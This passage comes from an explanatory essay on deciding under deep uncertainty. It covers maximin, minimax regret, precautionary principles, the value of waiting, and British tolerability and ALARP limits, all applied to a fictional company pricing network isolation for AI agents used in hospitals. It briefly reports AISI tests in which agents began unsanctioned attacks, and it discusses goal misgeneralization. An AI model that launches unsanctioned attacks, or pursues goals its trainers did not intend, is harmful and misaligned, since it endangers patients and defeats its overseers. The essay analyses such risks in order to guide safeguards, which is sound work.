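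They also proved that a person's choices follow the rule if and only if they satisfy a list of conditions, most of which are standard in decision theory. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you win $100 for guessing the colour of the next ball. A bet on either colour is worthless if every ball is the other colour. If you toss a fair coin to choose the colour, you have a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportions are. Many people would prefer the coin toss, and someone who judges each bet by its worst expected value has to prefer it.

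In the fictional case, each option's expected cost either stays constant or rises linearly with the chance of an attack, so the company has to check only the lowest and highest chances in its range.

| Option | Expected cost at 0.1% | Expected cost at 3% | Worst expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with safety training only | $10 million | $300 million | $300 million | $220 million |
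| Deploy behind network isolation | $51 million | $80 million | $80 million | $41 million |
| Do not deploy | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $490 million |

The company should now buy isolation whether it wants to minimize its worst expected cost or its maximum regret. An imperfect safeguard now counts as useful, because making an attack less likely lowers the worst expected cost even though it doesn't lower the worst loss. Harsanyi's objection is also much weaker. If better evidence lowered the top of the range, the worst expected cost of safety training alone would fall steadily with it, and the company would eventually stop paying for isolation.

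### How the range decides the answer

The company has replaced one disputed number with the two ends of a range, and the choice can depend heavily on the top end. If the bottom end stays at 0.1 percent, the recommendations change with the top end as follows.

| Top of the range | Smallest worst expected cost | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Safety training only | Safety training only |
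| 0.8% | Isolation | Safety training only |
| 3% | Isolation | Isolation |
| 50% | Do not deploy | Isolation |
| 100% | Do not deploy | Do not deploy |

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the company in this case acts as if the chance of an attack were the highest value in the range, so it buys isolation if that value is between 0.56 and 45 percent.

Regret also has a simple interpretation if the choice is between safety training alone and isolation. Let a and b be the bottom and top of the range, with the break-even probability p* somewhere between them. As before, L is the loss and r is the share of the chance that isolation removes. The company regrets buying isolation most if the chance turns out to be a, by rL(p* − a). It regrets refusing most if the chance turns out to be b, by rL(b − p*). It should therefore buy isolation if

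b − p* > p* − a, which is the same as (a + b)/2 > p*.

So a company that minimises its largest regret makes the same choice as one that minimises expected cost using the midpoint of the probability range. In the fictional case the midpoint is 1.55 percent, well above the break-even point of 0.56 percent. The company refused to call 0.68 percent its best estimate, but it is now acting as if the probability were more than twice as high, even though nobody chose that higher number.

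The 90 percent reduction from isolation may be uncertain too. If the company thinks isolation might do nothing, the worst expected cost of buying it is $350 million, compared with $300 million for safety training alone, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule again recommends against it. The company would have to be sure that isolation reduces the chance by at least a sixth. Minimax regret still recommends isolation, because the regret from buying a useless control is at most $50 million, while the regret from refusing one that worked could be $220 million.

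Dominitz and Manski discuss how to choose the list of possibilities, though they write about missing data, not pricing AI disasters. They say it is a mistake to rule out possibilities without good evidence, which they call incredible certitude, and also a mistake to ignore credible information and treat almost anything as possible. Their example is an American election poll from May 2024 in which fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted replied, and 54.4 percent of those who did supported Donald Trump. With no assumption about those who didn't reply, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Pollsters usually assume that the people who don't reply resemble those who do, which gives a precise answer based on little evidence. Dominitz and Manski prefer to assume that the two groups differ by no more than some stated amount, and to look for evidence about how large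 that amount should be.

The company's test record has a similar gap. It has no data on situations that its agents will meet in deployment but never met in testing, and more tests of the same kind won't provide any. The company could look for evidence on how much more often agents misbehave in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, and use it to defend the top of its range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) adds a practical reason to work with ranges, which is that conclusions that need only weak assumptions can win wide agreement and are less open to dispute than those that need strong ones.

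Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems built on the current approach will set the range better than people do. In the published machine-learning research they examined, researchers usually filled gaps by assuming that the missing data resemble the rest, the same assumption Dominitz and Manski criticise pollsters for making. They allow that companies may have unpublished methods, and that a future form of AI might find a better way to make such decisions.

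### Regret depends on the options listed

Minimax regret has a defect that minimax lacks. Adding an option to the list can change the ranking of the others, because minimax regret compares each option with the best alternative.

Suppose the company's range runs from 0.1 to 1 percent. Its largest regret is $40 million if it relies on safety training and $41 million if it buys isolation, so it chooses safety training. Then a supplier offers a perfect form of isolation for $55 million. If the chance is 1 percent, the best available option now costs $55 million instead of $60 million, which raises the largest regret for safety training to $45 million. The perfect version also has a largest regret of $45 million, because if the chance were 0.1 percent, the company would have wasted most of the money. Ordinary isolation still has a largest regret of $41 million, so the company now buys that. An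 offer the company rejects has changed its choice between the other two options.

Such a choice violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), a study of planning infrastructure investment, finds that violations are very widespread under minimax regret. They matter in practice because whoever draws up the list of options can influence the choice. A manager who didn't want to pay for isolation could leave the perfect version off the list, and a consultant who wanted to sell isolation could add it.

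Defenders of minimax regret have two replies. First, people do care how their choices will compare with what they might have done, and will give up some money on average to avoid regret. Second, the economist Jörg Stoye has given eight conditions that together imply minimax regret, so anyone who accepts all eight must accept the rule. Neither reply removes the problem for a regulator, who has to justify a decision to people with different lists of options. The regulator can at least reduce the problem by publishing the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets.

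### Minimax regret in climate and AI policy

Climate economists already use minimax regret when they can't agree on a model. Cai describes a study that used it to choose a climate policy without assigning probabilities to how strongly the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does, or how much weight to give the environment relative to economic growth. Another study applied it to cutting energy emissions when the pace of technical change is unknown.

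*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also proposes the rule for training AI agents, to address the problem of an agent learning a goal in training that fails to carry over to new situations. The training works like a game in which the agent settles on a way of behaving, and an adversary then picks the mix of situations where that behaviour falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that does well in this game doesn't fall very far short in any situation the adversary can pick. The adversary can't pick situations left out of the training, so the company would still have to worry about those.

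*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a policy choice about severe AI risk. An AI developer divides its computing power among research to make its models more capable, research to make them safer, and service to customers. A regulator must set the shares in advance for a period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The regulator doesn't know how safety research works, so Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or its results become less useful as models improve. In others, safety research also makes the models more capable, or the danger continues after the period ends.

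Regret here is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under the chosen shares than under the best shares a regulator could choose if they knew which possibility was true. The chosen shares must also meet two limits under all 13 possibilities. Customers can't lose more than 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have received during the period, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

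If customers can use all the computing power freed at the end of the period, the rule raises safety research from 5 to 14.5 percent and takes the increase entirely from customers. The largest regret is then 5.9 percentage points. If customers can't use any of it, the rule cuts capability research from 50 to 41 percent and raises safety research to 14 percent, and the largest regret is 4.9 points.

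A regulator loses very little by not knowing how productive safety research is. In the ten possibilities where safety research doesn't also advance capability, a regulator with full knowledge could improve on the fixed shares by at most 0.15 points. Nearly all the regret comes from the other three, where it does. In the version where customers pay, learning whether safety research advances capability would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, but learning whether it is unproductive would leave the largest regret unchanged. A regulator can use regret in this way to identify what is worth learning before it acts.

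But a small regret doesn't mean a small risk, and a regulator who saw only the regrets might wrongly believe the policy was safe. Under the same rule, the probability of catastrophe is 58 percent in the baseline case and more than 99 percent in the worst case. The regret in the worst case is zero because no other shares within the limits would do better.

The probabilities of catastrophe are illustrative, not estimates. Gan takes the starting figure of 75 percent at full speed and the 18-month period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the group's judgement that a stricter safety regime would cut the 75 percent to 40, which Gan interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause. Gan also assumes the starting shares of computing power and a tenfold increase in research speed. Lowering the 75 percent to 25 changes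 the level of risk but not who should pay for more safety research at this budget.

When regret is measured in percentage points, reducing the probability of catastrophe from 99 to 98 percent counts the same as reducing it from 2 to 1 percent, although the first change doubles the chance of survival and the second barely affects it. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret by the underlying hazard instead could rank the policies differently in the most dangerous cases.

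### When is eliminating the worst case justified?

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) tries to say when a regulator should use maximin despite these problems. He considers the kind of deep uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

Sunstein first sets aside cases of bounded uncertainty, where the probability lies within a known range. A regulator can often settle these by break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even at the low end. The fictional company's uncertainty is also bounded, but break-even analysis can only rule out declining to deploy, which is too expensive across the company's whole range. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends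 on where in that range the true probability lies.

When the uncertainty has no useful bounds, Sunstein starts from Rawls's three conditions for using maximin: the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and could face outcomes they could hardly accept under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is the better choice because an extra $50 doesn't justify the risk of being shot.

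One objection is that this is trivial, since nobody needs a theory to justify removing a possible catastrophe at almost no cost. Sunstein largely agrees. Real precautions are expensive, and he says eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He therefore thinks the condition that decision-makers care little about gains is too strict to be much use to regulators.

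Sunstein rejects the common objection that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. That would be true of someone who knew the odds and still looked only at the worst case, but by assumption the regulator doesn't know them. Some economists reply that people always have probabilities in mind, because their choices reveal them. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities, but that this doesn't show the dogs know how dangerous a passing car is. He takes more seriously the objection that complete uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually say something about the odds, for example that the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent.

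He proposes replacing Rawls's strict conditions with two questions: how much worse is the worst case than the other bad outcomes, and how much would be lost by avoiding it? A regulator may be able to answer both without probabilities, because they are about the size of the outcomes. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, but a ban would be foolish if a $10 million loss is tolerable. The fictional company's figures are much less favourable to going ahead, because it would be risking 1,000 deaths for a gain of $500 million. If it knew nothing about the chance of an attack, it would have a respectable case for not deploying, though a weaker one if the agents also saved many patients' lives.

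The two questions are harder to answer for a society than for one company. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and as many lesser dangers with known probabilities. Maximin would have the society spend heavily on each possible catastrophe, and after paying for even one it might have nothing left for a lesser danger with a 90 percent chance of happening. He still endorses strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting for more information would be unwise, even if people sometimes take too many precautions as a result.

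That advice is easier to follow for one threat than for 1,000. A regulator who can't guard against all of them needs a way to tell which are genuine. Gardiner would consider only realistic threats, but as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability.

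## When is a precautionary rule justified, and what does it leave unsettled?

A precautionary rule sets the standard of evidence for taking a threat seriously low enough to justify protection before anyone has proved the harm. In the fictional case, a weak version of the rule allows the company to isolate its agents, and a strong version forbids it to deploy them. Neither version gives a price for isolation.

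### The three parts of a precautionary rule

According to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle combines a damage condition (how bad the harm must be), a knowledge condition (how strong the evidence must be) and a remedy. One version is "If some evidence suggests that AI agents could kill 1,000 people, isolate them." A much more demanding version is "If it is possible that AI agents could kill anyone, ban them."

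A ban is only one possible remedy. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and repairing it afterwards. The company could decline to deploy, isolate the agents, connect them to fewer hospitals, or pay in advance for backup generators and a compensation fund. A rule that calls only for "precautionary measures" leaves open which of these to take and who should pay.

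The knowledge condition is hard to set. If it is very weak, almost every activity triggers the rule. If it is too strict, the rule doesn't apply where evidence is poor, which is where its supporters most want to use it.

### The weak version

The best-known weak version of the precautionary rule is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

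Under this rule, a manager can't refuse isolation just because nobody has proved that the agents would attack a hospital. But the manager can refuse it by arguing that the chance is 0.1 percent, so spending $50 million would prevent only $9 million of expected loss. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone can comply with the Rio wording without taking any precautions, as long as they don't use scientific uncertainty as their excuse.

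The term "cost-effective" doesn't determine the price either. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) interprets it to mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. On that reading, the company again has to ask whether the chance of an attack is above 0.56 percent.

Sunstein calls the weak version trivial because nobody demands complete proof before taking precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that regulators have often waited for proof, as they did with asbestos and lung disease. It also describes a review of supposedly excessive precautions by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Many of these cases involved no regulation at all, and most of the others involved mild, easily reversed regulation, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This evidence comes from past environmental and health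 policy, but the cause Steel suggests for such delays could also apply to AI: an influential party gains soon, while the harm to others is uncertain or distant.

### The strong version and the burden of proof

The Wingspread Statement, signed in 1998 by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. Under a precautionary rule this strong, the company may not deploy its agents until it has shown that they are safe.

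How hard it is to meet the burden of proof depends on what the company has to prove. Kaivanto equates proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability above 99 percent. The company would meet that standard if it had to prove that a year would pass without an attack, which it considers 99.32 percent likely. It would fail if it had to prove that its safety training had carried over, which it considers only 80 percent likely.

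The strictest precautionary rule Kaivanto discusses comes from 2002 testimony to a US Senate committee. It bans an activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, this would forbid deployment even behind isolation, since a 0.068 percent chance of an attack would remain.

Most defenders of a reversed burden of proof want the company to provide evidence that meets a stated threshold, not certainty. Reversing the burden gives the company a reason to look for dangers. If it can deploy until somebody else proves the agents dangerous, it may prefer not to investigate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a shared burden, in which critics must first provide some evidence of serious harm and the company must then provide information about its product. The incidents in AISI's tests would probably meet the critics' part of this burden.

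### When every option is dangerous

The strong version gives a clear answer in the original case only because not deploying the agents carries no danger. Suppose the agents would also find and fix weaknesses in hospital software, and could do this equally well in isolation. Their work would reduce the chance of human attackers killing 1,000 people during the year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Option | Chance of an attack by agents | Chance of an attack by people | Total, approximately |
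|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with safety training only | 0.68% | 0.5% | 1.18% |
| Deploy behind network isolation | 0.068% | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 1% | 1% |

A rule that forbids every option that might kill 1,000 people now forbids all three. Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that precautions have dangers too, so a rule against danger can prohibit both action and inaction. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies the objection to AI as a whole, which might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. Manson similarly objected to rules that respond to any possible catastrophe, because it is always possible that the precaution will cause one.

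Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks an unusual version, in which the slightest risk triggers the rule and the dangers on both sides are about equal. This is a good reply when the precaution has only minor side effects, but not in the altered case, where 1,000 people could die whatever the company does. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, makes the same criticism of versions that require a minimum amount of evidence, because they still contradict themselves whenever the evidence that the precaution is harmful also reaches the minimum.

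The company might say that it should keep its agents switched off because causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. Steel answers that this distinction can't justify regulation, because a government that bans something is also acting and is responsible for the harm its ban causes.

### Gardiner's limited principle

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner avoids the paralysis by recommending maximin only when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are realistic. Severe AI failures meet some of these four conditions much better than others.

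Estimates of the chance of a severe failure are unreliable, as the first condition requires, although the fictional company can give a range. The outcome is also bad enough to count as unacceptable, particularly if the failure could spread beyond one country. It is less clear whether the threat is realistic. AISI has shown that agents can begin unsanctioned attacks, but not that such attacks are likely to kill anyone.

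The remaining condition, that people care little about gains above what the safest option guarantees, is the hardest to meet. Not deploying the agents guarantees that they won't attack, but it gives up $500 million, or $50 for each of the ten million people the hospitals and power stations serve. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the danger is worth only about $7 per person at the mean chance, and $30 at 3 percent. Isolation costs $5 per person but doesn't guarantee safety.

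For AI as a whole, the gains people would give up are far larger, and one company's refusal to deploy does not guarantee safety if its competitors go ahead. Gardiner's principle fits smaller decisions better. If giving an agent control of a power station's emergency shutdown would save engineers a few hours but might cause a disaster, and the engineers can do the job safely without it, they should keep control.

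Few people would need a principle to reach that conclusion. Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many rules agree on it, and that the conditions give no guidance once they are relaxed. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that the principle is redundant, because someone who treats all outcomes as equally likely and maximises expected utility will make the same choices. But his method gives the cautious answer here by treating "attack" and "no attack" as equally likely. That puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent, nearly 17 times the top of the company's range, and nobody believes it is that high.

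*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk justifies precaution better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. On this view, a company that knew the exact chance of an attack could still have reason to pay more than the expected loss. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a central principle and argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does.

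### Steel's proportionality

Steel wants a principle that also works when precautions are expensive. He first says that decision-makers should avoid rules that let scientific uncertainty become a reason for endless delay. Decision-makers then adjust Manson's three parts to the case at hand, subject to proportionality, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the precautions that pass this test.

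These requirements resolve the altered case if the company judges each option by the highest chance of disaster it can't rule out. That chance is about 3.5 percent with safety training alone, 0.8 percent with isolation and 1 percent without deployment. A rule that forbids anything above 0.5 percent is inconsistent because it forbids all three options. A limit of 0.9 percent allows only isolation. A limit of 2 percent also allows not deploying, but isolation would be cheaper.

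Steel's method still requires someone to choose a safety target. In the original case, if the target is no chance of an attack at all, the company can't deploy. If the target is a chance below 0.5 percent, isolation is enough, because the chance is then at most 0.3 percent. But with that target the company should be willing to pay up to $500 million for isolation, since declining to deploy would be the only other way to meet it. At the mean chance, isolation prevents only $61 million of expected loss. The choice of target therefore largely determines the price, and efficiency only keeps the company from paying more than it must to meet it. (Fixed limits on risk are one way to set a target.)

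### Kaivanto's two kinds of error

Kaivanto treats precaution as a choice between two mistakes. A regulator can restrict a harmless technology (a false alarm) or permit a harmful one (a miss). The decision depends on how the expected costs of these mistakes compare, which is the ratio

R = (chance it is harmless × cost of a false alarm)/(chance it is harmful × cost of a miss).

For isolation, "harmful" means that the safety training hasn't carried over. Buying isolation when the company doesn't need it costs $41 million more than going without it, and going without it when the company does need it costs $220 million more than buying it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, R is (0.8 × 41)/(0.2 × 220), or about 0.75.

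The regulator also has evidence, which Kaivanto represents as a test score. Harmless systems score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, measured in standard deviations, so a larger d means that the test is better at telling them apart. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the regulator should restrict the technology if its score is above

ln(R)/d + d/2.

When R is very small, almost any score would exceed this threshold, so the regulator should impose the restriction without waiting for another test. Kaivanto calls this the red range. When R is very large, almost no score would reach the threshold, and the regulator should give a green light. In the amber range between them, the score could fall on either side of the threshold, so it makes sense to wait and monitor.

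Suppose d is 1 and the regulator counts 99 percent as practically certain. The red range then covers values of R below about 0.06, and the green range covers values above about 17. The fictional company's R of 0.75 is well inside the amber range. It should run the test, then buy isolation if the score is above 0.21.

If d is only 0.5, the amber range shrinks to about 0.28 to 3.6. If the test is uninformative, the amber range disappears and the regulator should restrict the technology whenever R is below 1, which is the ordinary expected-cost rule. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the science of AI risk have no reason to wait for its results, so they will demand either a ban or complete freedom, depending on which mistake they think is worse.

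The model applies to one restriction at a time. In the original case, for example, no value of d would justify declining to deploy, because doing so costs $200 million more than relying on safety training alone, even if the training has failed. Kaivanto also requires any restriction to pass a cost-benefit test before a regulator adopts it. The model therefore shows when weak precaution and expected value agree, but does not justify spending more than expected value supports.

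Kaivanto sees regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products on a limited scale under supervision, as a way to stay in the amber range. Sandboxes limit the cost of a miss while the regulator learns more. But Kaivanto argues that this justification doesn't extend to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products are built, because nobody can list all their uses or the cost of each mistake. A regulator might be able to sandbox the fictional agents for one hospital task, but not the model behind them. Even for a single task, opposing groups may never agree on which costs to use.

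### The case for cost-benefit analysis instead

Phillips-Robins, in an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that US agencies should use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks and reject the precautionary principle. One reason is that the principle often can't rank the available measures. No policy eliminates every chance of a pandemic, so a rule that requires ruling out the worst case can't help agencies choose between policies, and a looser rule amounts to little more than "Do something!" Applying the principle only above a minimum probability requires the numerical estimates it was supposed to avoid. A 0.01 percent risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001 percent risk of releasing a new pathogen is not, and explaining why requires an estimate of the damage.

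He also rejects deep uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking, using the familiar argument that every choice implies a probability. The argument is only partly convincing. A company that refuses isolation reveals which side of the break-even point it is acting on, but not whether it puts the probability at 0.5 percent or 0.001 percent, so its choice doesn't give us a mean to use in the next calculation.

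Phillips-Robins says agencies should be able to defend a policy in words and not rely on calculations alone, because of fat tails and tiny chances of enormous losses. In practice this could bring him close to supporters of a modest precautionary principle, since both would require reasons for acting on a threat that nobody can measure well.

### When waiting has a value

A decision-maker can also have reason to delay without a precautionary principle. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that expecting to learn more later is a reason against making an irreversible choice now. Their example was the development of wilderness. A government that preserves a forest can still decide to cut it down after learning more about its value, but it loses that option if it cuts the forest down first. The value of being able to use later information is called quasi-option value.

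Suppose the company is deciding whether to use more powerful agents for ten years. The benefits are still $500 million a year, but isolation isn't available. If the agents' safety training carries over, the yearly chance of an attack is again 0.1 percent, but if it doesn't, the chance is 20 percent. The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2, and there is no discounting.

If hospitals come to depend on the agents so completely that nobody can remove them, deploying now is worth $920 million in expectation, so it passes an ordinary expected-value test. But if a year of laboratory testing would reveal whether the training had carried over, the company could wait and deploy only if it had. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 × $490 million, or $3,528 million, even with the loss of a year's benefits.

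The advantage of waiting depends on two assumptions: that the company can't reverse the deployment, and that it can learn without deploying.

| Can the company stop later? | What reveals whether the training carried over? | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A year of testing | $920 million | $3,528 million |
| Yes | A year of testing | $3,620 million | $3,528 million |
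| No | Only a year of use | $920 million | $828 million |
| Yes | Only a year of use | $3,620 million | $3,228 million |

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a situation like the one in the first row. In their model, a new technology such as generative AI raises productivity growth but may cause a disaster, and some industries may be unable to give it up afterwards. Society learns about the danger over time, even if few industries use the technology. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. Companies that don't bear all the damage won't choose the best pace.

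Joshua Gans (2024) reaches a contrary result in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing the assumption about how society learns. If regulators discover harms mainly by seeing AI in use, delaying adoption also delays their discovery, so learning generally favours faster adoption. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible, as in the table's last row.

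Which model is more relevant depends on the failure. Laboratory tests may not reveal how agents behave among real patients and staff, so Gans's assumption is reasonable for common, minor errors. It is much less reasonable for a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would survive to apply the lesson.

Greater uncertainty doesn't always strengthen the case for caution. Kaivanto cites a condition from Gollier and colleagues (2000), who studied harmful substances that build up as people consume more. More scientific uncertainty is sure to justify consuming less now if people's "prudence", a measure of how strongly they save against an uncertain future, is at least twice their risk aversion. The utility function used earlier for risk aversion meets this condition only when γ is 1 or less, so a γ of 2 doesn't meet it.

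A company can sometimes learn from use without deploying at full scale. If it can stop later, a trial at a tenth of the normal size for the first year would be worth about $83 million less than full deployment, but would cut the chance of an attack in that year from about 4.1 percent to 0.4 percent. This assumes that the company would learn as much from a small trial as from a large one, which might not be true if the dangerous behaviour appears only when thousands of agents work together.

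## How do tolerability limits and the ALARP test work?

A tolerability limit is the maximum risk allowed, and the ALARP test determines how much a company must spend on reducing a risk that is already below that limit. In the fictional case, the test can require isolation even if the chance of an attack is only 0.1 percent. The limit may be much harder to meet. If the British limit on industrial accidents with many deaths applied to AI agents, the company couldn't deploy them even with isolation.

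### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first set out this framework for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they will live with it for some benefit, as long as somebody is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible.

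HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the framework to other hazards and divides risks into three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
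| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

For comparison, the average person in Britain had about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a given year from all causes. Construction workers had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying in an accident at work in 1999–2000, so even a fairly dangerous industry was well below the limit. HSE says the limits came from the activities hardest to control and are guidelines to interpret with common sense, not rigid benchmarks.

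The upper limit exists for fairness. It caps the risk that each person may have to bear for the benefit of others, which cost-benefit analysis does not do. Below the limit, the framework compares costs and benefits, with a bias towards safety.

### Many deaths at once

The risk from the fictional attack falls in the broadly acceptable region under the standard for individuals. The attack would kill 1,000 of the ten million people whom the hospitals and power stations serve, so at the mean chance of 0.68 percent a year, each person's yearly risk of death is about 0.7 in a million.

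Some people may face much more danger than the average. HSE therefore asks companies to assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to a chemical plant. For the agents, the hypothetical person might be a patient who depends on a ventilator all year. If an attack would kill 5 percent of such patients, each patient's yearly risk of dying in one is about 1 in 2,900 at the mean chance of an attack, well above the public limit. Isolation would lower the risk to about 1 in 29,000, which is tolerable.

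Neither figure accounts for how many people would die in a single accident. Safety analysts call the risk of many deaths in one accident societal risk and show it on an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Under one limit HSE proposes, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

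This limit comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. So the limit is based on a political judgement about one place and was not derived from the value of a life.

To apply it to other numbers of deaths, an analyst has to choose how steeply the line on the FN curve falls. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, used a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. The tolerable frequency then falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths:

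F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N.

The tolerability limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths is a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. The broadly acceptable region starts 100 times lower, at 1 in 10 million. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018), a paper by industrial safety consultants, draws the same line for accidents with up to 1,000 deaths.

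Using this limit for AI agents is only an illustration. HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The slope is also open to dispute. A slope of −2, which treats large accidents as more than proportionally bad, would lower the limit for 1,000 deaths to 1 in 2 million. HSE tells its staff that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, but it also notes research that questions building such an aversion into the formula. According to the withdrawn guidance, risks above the line were "uncomfortably high", and HSE did not force companies to reduce purely societal risks.

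### *Edwards* and gross disproportion

The ALARP test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to HSE, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been "reasonably practicable" for a mine's owner to secure the roof and walls of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

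As a formula, the test lets a company refuse a control only if

C/B > D,

where C is the cost of the control, B is the value of the harm it prevents, and D is the disproportion factor. If D is 1, this is the ordinary expected-cost rule. A larger D divides the break-even probability, which becomes C/(DrL) in the notation used earlier. For isolation, it falls from 0.56 percent to 0.28 percent if D is 2, 0.19 percent if D is 3, and 0.056 percent if D is 10.

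Those three factors are rules of thumb from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE says it has no formula for the factor and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it. In HSE's guidance for chemical sites, the factor is at least 1 and rises as the risk approaches the intolerable region, where the operator must act almost regardless of cost.

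The bias exists partly because estimates are imprecise, and a mistake does more harm when the risk is high. But HSE acknowledges that uncertainty is usually greatest for rare, severe accidents. A factor of 10 gives little protection if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

HSE also limits what a company can count as costs and benefits. Costs include only what the company itself must spend or lose, less any savings, while benefits include harm prevented to workers, the public and the wider community. Whether the company can afford the control is irrelevant. The fictional company worth $2 billion would therefore have to count the full $10 billion loss, and could no longer refuse isolation by arguing that most of the damage would fall on others.

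### What is it worth to prevent an explosion?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will operate for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The benefit of eliminating that chance is the number of people harmed times the value of preventing each harm, multiplied by the annual probability of 1/100,000 and by the 25 years of operation.

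| Harm | People | Value of preventing each case (2003 prices) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

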